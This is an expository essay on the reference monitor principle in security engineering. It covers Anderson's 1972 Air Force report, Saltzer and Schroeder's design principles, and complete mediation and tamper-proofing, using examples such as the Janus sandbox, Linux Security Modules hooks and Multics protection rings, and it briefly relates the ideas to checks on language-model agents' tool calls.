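# The reference monitor principle: why security engineering enforces policy outside the untrusted component

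## The 1972 problem and the reference monitor

A reference monitor is a check between a computer's programs and everything they can reach, such as files, devices and other programs. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the monitor allows or blocks the attempt according to a set of rules. The programs cannot change the rules, and the check works even if they misbehave. The idea got its standard form in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which the computer consultant James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force on behalf of a panel of specialists. Operating system designers adopted it (Microsoft designed its Windows NT line to contain a reference monitor), and engineers now place similar checks around language models that act on computers.

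### Users who share a machine but not a clearance

Early computers typically ran one user's job at a time, so an operator could keep a classified job apart from everything else. Time-sharing ended that in the 1960s by letting several people at separate terminals use one machine at once. Their programs and data sat together in main memory, as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of military computer security. Only the operating system, the program that runs the machine and shares it among users, kept each user's work separate.

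This conflicted with the Air Force's system of clearances, which set the highest level of secret a person may see (confidential, secret or top secret), with uncleared people below all three. Its safe but clumsy options were to clear every user for the most secret item on the machine, buy separate computers, or run classified work at night with the outside terminals disconnected. Anderson estimated that such arrangements raised system costs by around 40 percent on average, or about $100 million a year out of some $347 million. Two Air Force commands expected less than one percent of the data on their planned systems to be classified, but the precautions would still have to cover each entire system.

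The commands wanted a machine that people with different clearances, or none, could use at once, and many also needed to write their own programs on it. This second requirement meant that the attacker could be an authorized user. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines keep outsiders away from a computer, and the panel thought those defenses adequate and well understood. But they do not stop a person who already has an account and permission to run whatever code he likes. Anderson called this person the malicious user, partly to avoid arguing over motives, because a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk pose the same technical problem. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) admits that people often dismissed the worry about an agent already in place as paranoid, but replies that this worry was what kept the Air Force from mixing clearances on one machine.

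An older approach was to vet whoever wrote the software. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the study, had used it in the 1960s on a system that took in highly secret intelligence and put out unclassified instructions for aircraft in Southeast Asia. In *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (Yost, 2012), he recalls that programmers with high clearances wrote all of its software in a closed environment. He also recalls refusing to sign a report on the safety of nuclear-armed air-defense missiles. The report relied on officers turning keys, but the keys only fed a computer, which sent the launch signal. He says nobody knew how to inspect a program and establish that it did its job and nothing else. Both points matter more on an open machine, where users write the programs, many of them have no clearance, and reading their code would not settle whether it was harmless.

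### Why repair did not work

The operating systems of the day had controls, but their designers had meant them to guard against accidents. Anderson's panel drew on its experience of penetration exercises, in which a "tiger team" of friendly experts tries to break in, to estimate what a deliberate attack would cost. It estimated that one person who knew a commercial system could find and exploit a flaw in it as delivered in a month or less, for under $3,000. If the owner first repaired every known flaw, the cost rose to about $8,000. The report also describes a successful break-in on a system it doesn't name. Afterward, the user and the manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work.

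More fundamentally, even a failed attack would have proved little. No tiger team known to the panel had failed, but Anderson argued that if one had, the owner still would not have known whether the system was secure, because the team might not have been very good. The panel therefore wanted a system whose security someone could establish by examining it, and that required a single part to examine.

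According to Anderson, the successful attacks all involved the same event. The attacker's program, or the operating system working on its behalf, made a reference to some program or data that the attacker had no authority to use. A reference is any attempt to read, write or run something. If a mechanism checked every reference against the user's authority, the cleverness of the attacking program would no longer matter. Anderson presents this as a hypothesis. Nobody had yet built such a system for general use, and the entry in his cost table that marks a fully redesigned system as "blocked" to the malicious user is a forecast.

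### Subjects, objects and the matrix

In this model, a subject is an active entity that asks for access, usually a running program acting for some user. An object is anything a subject may ask to access, such as a file, a device or a stretch of memory. One program can start or stop another, so a subject can also be an object. The policy is the set of rules that determines which subject may do what to which object. An authority outside the programs set the Air Force's policy, which came from the military rules on secrecy.

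The access matrix is a way of writing the policy down. Each subject has a row, each object has a column, and the cell where they meet lists the kinds of access allowed. In this invented example, Adams has a secret clearance and Baker has none:

| | Weather file | Target list | Forecasting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program running for Adams | read | read, write | execute |
| Program running for Baker | read, write | (nothing) | execute |

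The reference monitor is the abstract check that compares every attempted access with this matrix. On a real computer, hardware and software together perform the check, and Anderson calls that combination the reference validation mechanism. The security kernel is the software part of this mechanism plus the functions that keep the policy up to date, such as the programs an administrator uses to grant Baker a new right.

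Suppose Baker sits down at a terminal, starts a program he wrote himself, and the program tries to read the target list.

1. At login the system has already established that this person is Baker. Whatever he starts from the terminal runs on his behalf.
2. The program cannot get at the disk by itself, so it has to ask. Its request names an object (the target list) and a kind of access (read).
3. The mechanism works out who is asking from its own records of which program is running for whom. It does not take the program's word for it.
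4. It looks up Baker's cell for the target list, finds nothing there, and refuses.

If the program had asked for the weather file, the mechanism would have found "read" in the cell and allowed the request. A request to delete the same file would fail, because the monitor has to check the kind of access as well as the object.

If the monitor allows the request, an operating system routine fetches the data for Baker's program. Systems in 1972 got this step wrong. Anderson insists that while the routine works for Baker, it may reach only what Baker may reach. The monitor also applies the permissions of whoever runs a program, regardless of who wrote it. Even if Baker wrote the forecasting program, the monitor checks it against Adams's row when Adams runs it.

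The mechanism's decisions never depend on what a program is for or whether it is honest. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that became the other founding text of the subject, describes the same arrangement as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard. The guard demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has.

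### Three requirements

A check like this is worth having only under certain conditions, and Anderson names three, with a reason for each.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof. He treats this as obvious, since a program that can alter the mechanism can make its decisions meaningless. The second volume adds that the possibility of alteration, whether through a program or by hand, would prevent the system from being certified, meaning formally accepted as secure by the responsible authority. Keeping the mechanism out of the programs' reach depends on hardware as much as software.

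Every reference must invoke the mechanism, including references that the operating system itself makes. Later writers call this requirement complete mediation. Anderson allows a designer to exempt some programs from the check, but those programs can then break the policy. They therefore become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to examine, so each exemption adds code that the designer must verify.

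Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured." This is the verifiability requirement. All the security of the system rests on the mechanism, so unless somebody can establish that it works correctly in every case, there is no basis for certifying anything. In one place the second volume requires a mechanism small enough to test "exhaustively if necessary"; in another, it in effect requires one capable of proof. Those are rather different standards, and people argued for a long time about how small is small enough.

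The mechanism must meet all three requirements, because a small one fails if programs can bypass it, and an unavoidable one fails if nobody can check it. The panel hoped that meeting all three would drastically reduce the amount of code that security depends on. If the mechanism was correct, Baker could not read the target list even if the rest of the operating system was full of mistakes.

### The GCOS III case

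Anderson applied the requirements to a machine the Air Force knew well, Honeywell's HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. He chose the hard case of general use, in which people write and run their own programs.

The machine's hardware has a bounds register, which holds the limits of the running program's memory area. If a user's program tries to access an address outside those limits, the hardware stops it. This is already a simple reference monitor, and it checks every memory reference the user's program makes.

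But to read a file or print a line, a user's program has to call the supervisor, the central part of the GCOS III operating system. Most of GCOS III runs in supervisor state, a privileged mode in which the hardware suspends the bounds check. While the supervisor works on a user's request, it is in effect an extension of that user, and nothing checks its references. So the machine and operating system together violate the requirement that every reference invoke the mechanism.

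The hardware limited what the designers could do. Anderson explains that an operating system needs access to all of memory to do its job, and that machines of this type offered only two settings, confined or unconfined. There was no convenient way to give a service routine access to its caller's memory and nobody else's. On most systems the routine could not even find out who had called it, so it could not judge whether the caller had a right to use the addresses it supplied. An attacker could exploit this. Suppose Baker's program asks the supervisor to copy some data and supplies an address outside its own area. The hardware would stop Baker's program from accessing that address directly, but it will not stop the supervisor from doing so on the program's behalf. Unless the routine's programmer included a check on the address, the copy goes through.

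Anderson considers whether the GCOS III supervisor itself, with all the tests its programmers put into it, could count as the reference validation mechanism, rather than the bounds register alone. The check would then no longer be missing when the supervisor runs. But GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyze or test completely. This defense therefore meets the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked but fails the requirement that it be small enough to analyze and test, as one would expect from Anderson's remark about exempted programs.

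On tamper-proofness, he says only that a number of penetration exercises against GCOS III had succeeded, which he calls sufficient comment. This is the least developed of the three verdicts. An attacker can get past the controls without altering them, so a successful penetration doesn't prove tampering. The second volume describes attacks of both sorts. An attacker who has gained supervisory control can use existing parts of the operating system to fetch data he has no right to see. He can also add to the operating system or temporarily replace parts of it, and only this second method is plainly tampering.

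Anderson says that similar criticism applies to every other commercially available system. IBM's 360 and 370 machines used protection keys where the Honeywell used bounds, but the supervisor in IBM's OS/360 operating system could run with a key that gave it access to all of memory. The panel saw more promise in machines such as the Honeywell 6180, which ran the Multics operating system. Its hardware checked each running program's references against that program's table of permitted references, and the same table could also restrict the operating system's service routines.

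### What the report sets aside

The monitor enforces Baker's permissions on the assumption that the person at the terminal is Baker. Anderson leaves authentication, which establishes who that person is, outside the concept, along with physical protection of the machine and its tapes and protection of the communication lines. He thought that existing techniques could handle these. If they fail, an impostor can get Baker's access even though the monitor is enforcing the policy correctly.

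The model also excludes hardware faults. It assumes that the machine works or tolerates its own failures, though Anderson concedes that the engineering of the day could not guarantee this. He is not very worried, because faults had had little effect on security in several large shared systems, apart from a few isolated incidents.

Another gap concerns the people who build the system. A programmer at the manufacturer could plant a trap door, a hidden way in that opens when the system receives some unusual input. The panel had no evidence that anyone had done this in existing systems, but it saw no technical obstacle and noted that computer sites installed manufacturers' updates without question. It proposed having people with security clearances write the security-related parts in a secure environment. This kept the old practice of vetting programmers but limited it to the kernel, where the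 small number of people and small amount of code made it practical.

### Whose idea it was

The access matrix is older than the report. Anderson takes his picture of it from a paper that Scott Graham and Peter Denning published earlier in 1972. The archive's summary of Butler Lampson's interview with Yost (2014) attributes the matrix to Lampson, a computer scientist who had published on protection structures in 1969.

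Credit for the monitor itself is harder to assign. People generally give it to Anderson, but MacKenzie and Pottinger write that the panel took both the reference monitor and the security kernel from Schell, and the abstract of Schell's interview with Yost also describes him as formulating the two concepts. Denning said in 2008, after Anderson's death, that Anderson had acknowledged the Graham and Denning paper as his source. Denning said that he got the idea from Jack Dennis of MIT, who had probably picked it up in discussions at Project MAC, the institute's time-sharing project.

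The closest thing to contemporary evidence is a sentence in Anderson's second volume that traces both the concept and its three conditions to the work of Lampson, Graham and Denning "and others." This is evidence against anyone having invented the monitor from nothing in 1972, but Schell may still have turned a research idea into something the Air Force could demand of a supplier. He had been a graduate student at MIT himself, so the rival accounts may well share an origin there.

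### Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial has a wider aim than the Air Force report, covering airlines, warehouses and credit bureaus as well as the military. As in the report, the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that preventing all unauthorized acts is a negative requirement, because showing that a system meets it means showing that the designer anticipated every possible threat. Nobody had a method for doing that, so they offer eight principles drawn from experience.

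- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, because ordinary use will never reveal an unwanted path and only close inspection finds it.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule permits it, so that a mistake tends to lock somebody out, and gets noticed.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, and be wary of remembering an old answer to save time.
- Open design: let anyone examine the mechanism, and rely on the secrecy of keys or passwords alone.
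- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys in different hands.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the rights that the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: keep the machinery that all users share to a minimum, since any shared part may leak information from one to another.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

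Two of Anderson's requirements appear on the list, as complete mediation and economy of mechanism, but tamper-proofness does not. Saltzer and Schroeder treat it as a result of good design. The supervisor stores the table of permissions in its own memory, and the isolation that separates users from one another also keeps them away from the table. The second principle settles what an empty cell in the matrix should mean, which the three requirements leave open. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to a 1965 suggestion by E. L. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel.

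The two texts differ most in how strong their claims are. Anderson holds that a mechanism missing any one of his three properties cannot be considered secure. Saltzer and Schroeder say their principles are not absolute rules and work best as warnings, so a design that violates one needs careful review but may turn out to be fine. They also caution that focusing on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the surrounding system.

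## Complete mediation: checking every access

Complete mediation requires a monitor to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder regard it as the main support of a protection system. They conclude that a designer must identify who made each request, check accesses even while the machine is starting up, failing or under repair, and be skeptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

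### Who is asking, and when

The monitor uses its own records, not information supplied by the program, to establish that a request came from Baker. In Saltzer and Schroeder's design, the record is a label that the system attaches to each running program and that the program cannot change. The designer must therefore protect the list of who may do what and the link between users and labels, as well as the objects themselves. If Baker's program could acquire Adams's label, the monitor would apply Adams's permissions to Baker even though the check itself worked correctly.

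The principle also extends to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. During start-up, a machine has to read some files before it has loaded the rules about who may read them. After a crash, a repair program may need to read the whole disk, including files that ordinary users are not allowed to open. If the monitor works only while the system is running normally, an attacker who can crash or restart the system has a way around it.

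### When a cached decision outlives the permission

Checking takes time, and Saltzer and Schroeder described the extra work of following the principle literally. In their example, each block of memory has its own list of users and permissions, and the hardware consults the list at every reference. The processor sends the user's identity, the kind of access and the location to the memory system, which searches the list for the user and checks the permission before accessing the data. One write by the program therefore requires a search and several memory references. They thought nobody was likely to build such a system.

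One proposal is to give the processor "shadow" registers, small stores that the running program cannot see. The first time a program uses a block, the hardware makes the full check and copies the resulting permission into a shadow register. It then checks each later reference against that copy.

The copy can go out of date. Suppose Baker may read and write the weather file, which is in memory, and an administrator then realizes that the file contains something sensitive.

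| Time | Event | List for Baker | Shadow register | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Baker's program writes to the file for the first time | read, write | empty, then read, write | full check, allowed |
| 9:10 | The administrator removes Baker from the list | nothing | read, write | |
| 9:11 | Baker's program writes again | nothing | read, write | allowed, wrongly |
| 9:12 | The system clears all shadow registers | nothing | empty | |
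| 9:13 | Baker's program writes again | nothing | empty | full check, refused |

Without the step at 9:12, Baker would keep his access for as long as the register kept its contents. Saltzer and Schroeder say that to make revocation complete, the system must clear the shadow registers of every processor and restart any list search already under way. Without the restart, a search that read the list just before 9:10 might finish just after 9:12 and load the old answer into a register the system had just cleared.

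Whether to revoke access at once is a separate question. Letting Baker finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just discovered a secret in the file, but cutting him off mid-job may ruin his work. Saltzer and Schroeder don't settle this, but they do say that the rules for changing permissions matter at least as much as the permissions themselves.

Revocation is harder still in a capability system, where a program holds an unforgeable ticket for each object it may use and the monitor checks only that the ticket is good. The ticket is a remembered decision, and the holder can copy it and pass it on. In the simplest version, the owner cannot find the copies, so he can revoke access only by destroying the object, which also cuts off everyone he still trusts. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a remedy by the computer scientist David Redell, in which the ticket points to an intermediate object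 that points to the real one. The owner creates a separate intermediate object for each person and destroys it to withdraw that person's access.

### Where the check can sit

The hardware check on memory is the most thorough, because every memory reference has to go through the circuit that performs it. But the circuit checks only addresses, so it can stop a program from reading location 5,000 but can't apply rules about files, a user's mailbox or network connections. Programs use disks much less often than memory, so designers commonly check disk access in software, inside the operating system.

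Programs reach that software through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel (its privileged core) to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A program that can make no system calls can do little except compute in its own memory. The system-call boundary is therefore an attractive place for a check. It also has a limited number of entry points, and requests there concern files and connections, which policies usually cover.

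Checking system calls in a shared library does not provide complete mediation. Unix programs normally make system calls through library routines, so a designer can substitute a library that checks each request first. Jain and Sekar (2000), in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, note that this is simple and very efficient, but that a program can bypass the library by making the system call directly.

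The remaining option is to put checks deeper inside the kernel, just before it acts on a particular object. Much of what engineers know about choosing between the boundary and the interior comes from one sandbox they built at the boundary and then had to rebuild. People who now place checks on the tool calls of language-model agents (structured requests for other software to act) face a similar choice.

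### Janus

In the mid-1990s, web browsers passed many downloaded files to separate "helper" programs. Clicking on a PostScript document, for example, might start a viewer based on ghostscript. PostScript is a format for printed pages, but it is also a full programming language, and older versions of ghostscript let a malicious document start other programs and read or write the user's files. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, a sandbox built to confine such helpers.

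Unix already had a reference monitor, but it separated one user's account from another's. The viewer ran with all the rights of the user who opened the document, so a hostile document could ruin that user's files without breaking any rule. Rewriting every helper to be safe was unrealistic, since ghostscript alone had more than 60,000 lines of code. Goldberg and colleagues also rejected changes to the kernel, partly because users would need an administrator to install them and because a mistake there could expose the whole system. So they put the check in an ordinary program, separate from the helper, and used a debugging facility in the Solaris operating system.

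1. The user, or the browser, starts Janus and names the helper to run. Janus reads a configuration file that lists, for example, which directories the helper may use.
2. Janus creates a new process (a running program with its own memory) and cleans it up. It closes unnecessary files, sets limits on memory, moves to a sandbox directory, and turns off core dumps, the files that Unix writes when a program crashes. Then the helper starts inside this process.
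3. When the helper makes a system call that Janus monitors, Solaris stops the helper and wakes Janus, which examines the call and its arguments.
4. Janus either lets the call proceed or makes it fail. If the helper starts a further program, Janus makes a copy of itself to watch that one too.

A call goes through only if a rule allows it, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. The sample policy always refused some calls, such as the one that attaches a new disk, and always allowed others, such as the one that ends the program. It allowed or refused the helper's requests to open files based on the file's name and whether the request was to read or write.

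Janus did not check individual reads and writes. When Unix opens a file, it gives the program a number, called a descriptor, and the program passes this number in every later read or write. Goldberg and colleagues reasoned that a descriptor was useful only if it came from a call like open, which Janus did check. This is another cached decision, like the shadow register. It is reasonable here because Janus loads its policy before the helper starts, so a permission is unlikely to change while the helper is running. It also depends on the cleanup in step 2, because a descriptor left open from before the helper started would give it access that Janus had never approved.

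The shortcut was also the main reason Janus was fast. Goldberg and colleagues timed seven PostScript files in ghostscript and nine films in a video player called mpeg_play, running each file 50 times with Janus and 50 times without it. They found no statistically significant slowdown. Ordinary computation, reads and writes all ran at full speed, and the calls that Janus intercepted were slow even without it. The two programs presumably spent most of their time computing and drawing, so the result may not apply to a program that opens thousands of small files.

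Goldberg and colleagues had run only simple tests of Janus's confinement, and they asked outside researchers to look for flaws. The most detailed response came from within the Janus project.

### Paths with no check

Janus's developers had rebuilt it several times by the time Garfinkel (2003) described his experience with it in *Traps and Pitfalls*. Unix's debugging facilities had proved to be a poor foundation for security, so the new Linux version added code to the kernel, which the original designers had wanted to avoid. A small kernel module intercepted the system calls, and a separate program outside the kernel still made the decisions.

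Many of the problems he reports arise because a Unix program can affect the same resource in many ways. A monitor for files will cover the calls that open, rename and delete them, but creating a certain kind of local communication channel also puts an entry in the file system. A program that is not allowed to open any file can still create one by crashing, if the system writes a core dump. This is a small example of Saltzer and Schroeder's point about recovery, and the 1996 prototype had dealt with it by turning core dumps off.

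A program can also gain access through another program, because Unix lets one process pass an open descriptor to another. The receiving program can then use a file or connection that it never asked the kernel to open. Garfinkel imagines two confined programs, one that may read secret data but not use the network, and another that may use the network but not read the data. If the monitor doesn't check descriptors passed between processes, the two programs can leak the secret together.

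A confined program may also get around its limits through services that run outside the sandbox. For example, Linux programs could use a background service to look up entries in the system's list of users. If the policy lets a confined program talk to this service, the program may obtain data it could not read itself, because the service reads it under its own permissions. The GCOS III supervisor had the same fault, since it fetched data for a user without applying that user's limits.

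Refusing everything the policy does not mention helps with some of this, because a system call the designer forgot will fail. It does not help when the designer allows a call without knowing about one of its effects. According to Garfinkel, a key difficulty is knowing all the side effects and less obvious routes in an interface as complicated as Unix's.

### Between the check and the use

A monitor that checks every request can still approve the wrong one if its information is out of date. One version of Janus had to enforce a rule that a web server could accept connections on a certain port using TCP but not UDP, the other main internet protocol for carrying data. Janus kept its own record of which protocol each descriptor used, but its programmers had overlooked a call that makes an existing descriptor number refer to a different connection. After such a call, the record could list a UDP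 connection as TCP, and Janus would allow it. Garfinkel says that experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody caught the mistake until a rewrite years later. The fix was to stop keeping a separate record and get the information from the kernel, where it was always correct.

Querying the kernel is not enough if the result can change a moment later. The standard example uses a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to another file. Two cooperating programs, A and B, run in the same sandbox.

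1. A asks to open "notes," which at this moment is a link to a file that the policy allows.
2. The monitor follows the link, finds the permitted file, and approves the request.
3. B changes the link so that it points to a forbidden file.
4. The kernel carries out A's request. It follows the link again and opens the forbidden file.

Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The monitor's decision was correct when it was made, and no program bypassed the check. The monitor approved a name, but the kernel later looked that name up again and opened whatever it then led to. The same gap appears whenever another program can alter something that helps determine what a request means. Garfinkel found versions in which a second program changed the text of the file name in memory, moved a directory, or switched the current directory shared by two threads (parallel strands of one program).

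He first tried to close the gap for links by forbidding the operations that caused trouble. If Janus stopped programs from creating links to forbidden files, they could still use links that already existed. If it also stopped them from creating or renaming any link, they could rename a directory that contained a suitable link. If it refused to open links at all, it checked only the last part of a file's path, and a directory earlier in the path might also be a link. He concluded that such restrictions could not solve the problem in general without making the tool fragile.

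Making the kernel use exactly what the monitor had checked worked better. When a program made a call, the new kernel module copied the file name into kernel memory, which the program could not alter. Janus read that copy, and the kernel then used the same copy to carry out the request. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. The module also had the kernel work out the file's full name, which Janus had earlier tried to do itself and got wrong. This made the program that made the access decisions several hundred lines shorter.

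The copy protects the name but not the links on the disk. To protect the links, Garfinkel suggests having a trusted go-between open files for the program, or forcing the program to follow a path one step at a time so that Janus can check each step. He reports promising early experiments with the go-between. Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, and he knew of no similar tool outside the kernel that did.

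Refusing a call can also do harm. Some Unix programs start with full administrative rights and then make a system call to give them up. Garfinkel found several common services that never checked whether this call had succeeded. If a sandbox refuses the call, such a service keeps running with the rights it was trying to drop. He recommends either allowing calls that reduce a program's rights or stopping the program.

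These problems remain relevant. MIT's *Lecture 7* (2025), from an operating systems course, used both Janus papers, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) proposed solutions to the pitfalls of intercepting system calls.

### Hooks inside the Linux kernel

*Access Control Fundamentals*, a chapter from a textbook on secure operating systems, gives three questions for testing complete mediation: whether the monitor checks the same objects that the operation will use, whether it covers every resource, and how anyone can verify that it does. A check at the system-call boundary has difficulty with the first. Opening one file may involve several directories and links, each with its own permissions, but at the boundary the monitor has only a name. It has to find the objects itself, which duplicates the kernel's work, and the kernel may then find different ones.

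Linux Security Modules, a framework adopted in version 2.6 of the Linux kernel, avoids this by making the check later. The kernel has hooks at many points where it is about to do something sensitive. Each hook calls a separate security module, such as SELinux or AppArmor, which applies a policy and allows or denies the operation. When a program opens a file, the kernel calls a hook for each directory it searches, each link it follows and the file itself, in each case after it has found the object. The module therefore checks the kernel's own record of the file. If somebody changes a link after that, the kernel still holds the record that the module approved.

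Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) say in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that checks inside the kernel have security and speed advantages over checks at the system-call boundary. But it is harder to verify that these kernel hooks cover everything, because they are scattered through a very large program, whereas the boundary has a known list of entry points. One missing hook leaves a path with no check.

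Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) also looked for such gaps by analyzing the kernel's source code without running it. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, they used CQUAL, a tool that lets a programmer attach extra labels to the types in a C program. They labeled kernel objects "unchecked" until a hook had approved them and "checked" afterward, and required the functions that perform sensitive operations to accept only checked objects. If an unchecked object could reach one of those functions, CQUAL reported a type error, much as a compiler does when a program uses text as a number. Because this analysis doesn't depend on running the kernel, it can cover routes that no test has taken.

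Zhang and colleagues report that they could verify complete mediation for operations on key kernel data structures. They also found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that an attacker could exploit one of them, in the code that lets a program lock a file. The kernel checked one variable and then acted on another, and the connection between the two could change in the meantime. Moving the check into the kernel had made this kind of error less likely, but kernel programmers could still introduce it.

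The verification could miss some gaps in mediation. If CQUAL had marked a directory entry as checked, it also treated the file record inside that entry as checked, even if no hook had approved the record. Zhang and colleagues knew how to correct this but had not yet done so. CQUAL also had a blind spot where kernel code converts an object from one type to another, so they wrote a script to mark the result as unchecked. Their finding of complete mediation therefore depends on the tool's assumptions as well as on the kernel.

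It also applies only to the version of the kernel that they examined. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, warn that because the hooks sit among the kernel's ordinary code, a programmer who changes that code for an unrelated reason can accidentally open a security hole. A new feature that reaches files by a new route has no hook unless somebody adds one, so someone has to repeat the analysis as the kernel changes.

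## Tamper-proofness: keeping the check out of the program's reach

Linux can rely on hooks inside its kernel only because ordinary programs cannot write to the kernel's memory. A program that could write there could replace a hook with an instruction that does nothing, so covering every path with hooks would no longer protect the system. Anderson thought the need for a tamper-proof mechanism too obvious to argue. How to build one is less obvious, because the check, its rules and the programs it restrains all share a computer, and often the same memory.

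### A register, a bit and a fixed entry point

Saltzer and Schroeder start with a small example, a machine that holds several users' programs in one memory and lets them share nothing. The processor's descriptor register holds a base, the lowest address the running program may use, and a bound, the number of locations it may use from there. Circuitry between the processor and the memory checks every address against these numbers. If Baker's program has a base of 40,000 and a bound of 10,000, it can use only locations 40,000 to 49,999. The bounds register on the Air Force's Honeywell machine did the same job.

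The register protects nothing if Baker's program can load new numbers into it. A designer could restrict which numbers a program may load, but Saltzer and Schroeder find it easier to restrict which programs may load them. They add a privileged bit to the processor, and the instruction that loads the register works only when this bit is on. The supervisor runs with the bit on, and users' programs run with it off.

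Now the bit needs protection. Users' programs can't simply lose all power over it, because they have to call the supervisor for services. So the processor gives them a single instruction that turns the bit on and, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a location fixed in advance. Suppose Baker's program tries to break out:

1. It writes to location 60,000. The address is outside its bounds, so the hardware stops it.
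2. It tries to load a larger bound into the descriptor register. The privileged bit is off, so the hardware refuses.
3. It uses the instruction that turns the bit on. The bit goes on, but the next instruction to run belongs to the supervisor.
4. It tries to enter the supervisor at a different place, just past the code that examines requests. The hardware allows entry only at the fixed location.
5. It tries to edit the supervisor's table of everyone's bases and bounds. The table is in the supervisor's own memory, so this attempt fails for the same reason as the write to location 60,000.

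Using a protection mechanism to protect itself is common, and it is economical because the designer needs no second mechanism to protect the first. Saltzer and Schroeder remark that people sometimes find this confusing. The strategy puts a heavy burden on the supervisor, because the hardware will enforce the supervisor's mistakes, such as entering the wrong base for Baker or returning control to his program with the bit still on.

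### Descriptors within the program's reach

The same scheme can fail if the designer leaves one piece exposed. Anderson favored machines built around descriptors, but he did not think descriptors alone made a machine secure. His counterexample was the Burroughs 6700, which left some descriptors accessible to users' programs, so it was very difficult to be sure that a malicious programmer had not altered them. Even if the hardware checked every reference, it might check some against values an attacker had chosen.

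A descriptor in a program's own memory can still be safe if the hardware controls how the program may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a machine that adds a tag bit to every word of memory. The processor will load a descriptor only from a word whose tag is on. One special instruction copies a valid descriptor from a register into memory and turns the tag on, while every ordinary write turns the tag off. A program can store its descriptors anywhere and copy them freely, but changing even one digit turns the tag off and makes the word plain data, so a capability system can use tags to make its tickets unforgeable.

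### Rings, processes and virtual machines

A single privileged bit forces a designer to give each part of the operating system either all rights or none, which was the problem with GCOS III. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, by Schroeder and Saltzer, describes how Multics instead had eight numbered levels of privilege within one running program, called rings 0 to 7. Whatever a program may do in one ring it may also do in every lower-numbered ring, so ring 0 has the most rights. Each segment (a block of memory with its own access rules) carries numbers that set the highest ring from which a program may read, write or run it. The processor keeps track of the current ring and compares it with these numbers at every memory reference.

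Suppose Adams wants to let Baker use a sensitive file, but only through a program that records each use. Adams sets the file's read limit at ring 3, makes the recording program run in ring 3, and allows calls to it from rings 4 and 5. Baker's own programs run in ring 5. If one of them tries to read the file directly, the hardware compares 5 with 3 and blocks the read. Baker's programs can call the recording program, but only at locations that Adams has listed as gates. The call lowers the ring to 3, the recording program records the use and reads the file, and the return raises the ring to 5 again. Baker can't skip the recording by jumping to the instruction after it, because that location isn't a gate. A gate works like the supervisor's fixed entry point, except that Adams can create one.

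Moving to a higher-numbered ring needs no gate, because it only takes rights away. But if a ring 0 procedure accidentally transferred control to one of Baker's programs, Baker's code would run with the supervisor's rights. To prevent this, the hardware also stores the lowest ring in which each procedure may run.

Rings protect code in ring 3 from code in ring 5, but not the reverse, so they can't protect two programs in one process from each other. Schroeder and Saltzer say that only in hindsight did they come to see rings as a restricted form of a more general scheme. The Multics designers had thought of rings as a natural extension of the two-setting machines, and chose them because they solved the most pressing problems and looked certain to work. Giving each program its own unrelated set of rights with cheap, simple hardware was still a difficult research problem.

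Programs that distrust each other can instead run as separate processes, each with its own map of memory, so that none can write to another's locations. Janus, for example, ran in a separate process from the helper it watched. Virtual machines separate users further, because the supervisor gives each one what looks like a whole computer, with its own processor, memory, storage and terminal connections. Anderson considered this approach, citing IBM's CP-67, and thought it could control programs adequately but might not let users share enough data and programs. It therefore suited sites where users only needed to share the hardware.

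### Who may change the rules

A program that cannot tamper with the monitor may still gain forbidden access by changing the rules that the monitor applies. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever access file X. Looking for O'Hara's name in the rules for file X isn't enough, because he may have the right to change those rules and add himself. If he doesn't, he may have the right to change who can change them, and so on. The rules therefore need access rules of their own, and somebody has to decide where the series stops.

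One answer is what Saltzer and Schroeder call self control. Each object has a list of users and their permissions, and one of the permissions is the right to modify the list. The object's creator starts with all the rights. To answer the question about O'Hara, one reads the list for file X and then considers what the people who can modify it might do. The scheme can be too rigid. If a member of a finance department falls ill, nobody can give a colleague access to that person's budget file unless the owner arranged it in the list beforehand.

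Hierarchical control avoids this by arranging the lists in a tree. The system administrator controls the departments' lists, and each department's administrator controls the lists below. O'Hara may have no entry for file X and no right to modify its list, but if he can modify lists at the department level, he can give himself access to everything underneath. The finance department can get its budget file, but nothing restrains the administrators higher in the tree. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore describe a further field that triggers an action whenever somebody changes a list. The action could be to log the change, delay it for a day, or hold it until a second person requests the same change. They compare this with a bank manager who can authorize a withdrawal without the passbook, but only after advertising its loss in a newspaper.

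### A hostile program with its user's rights

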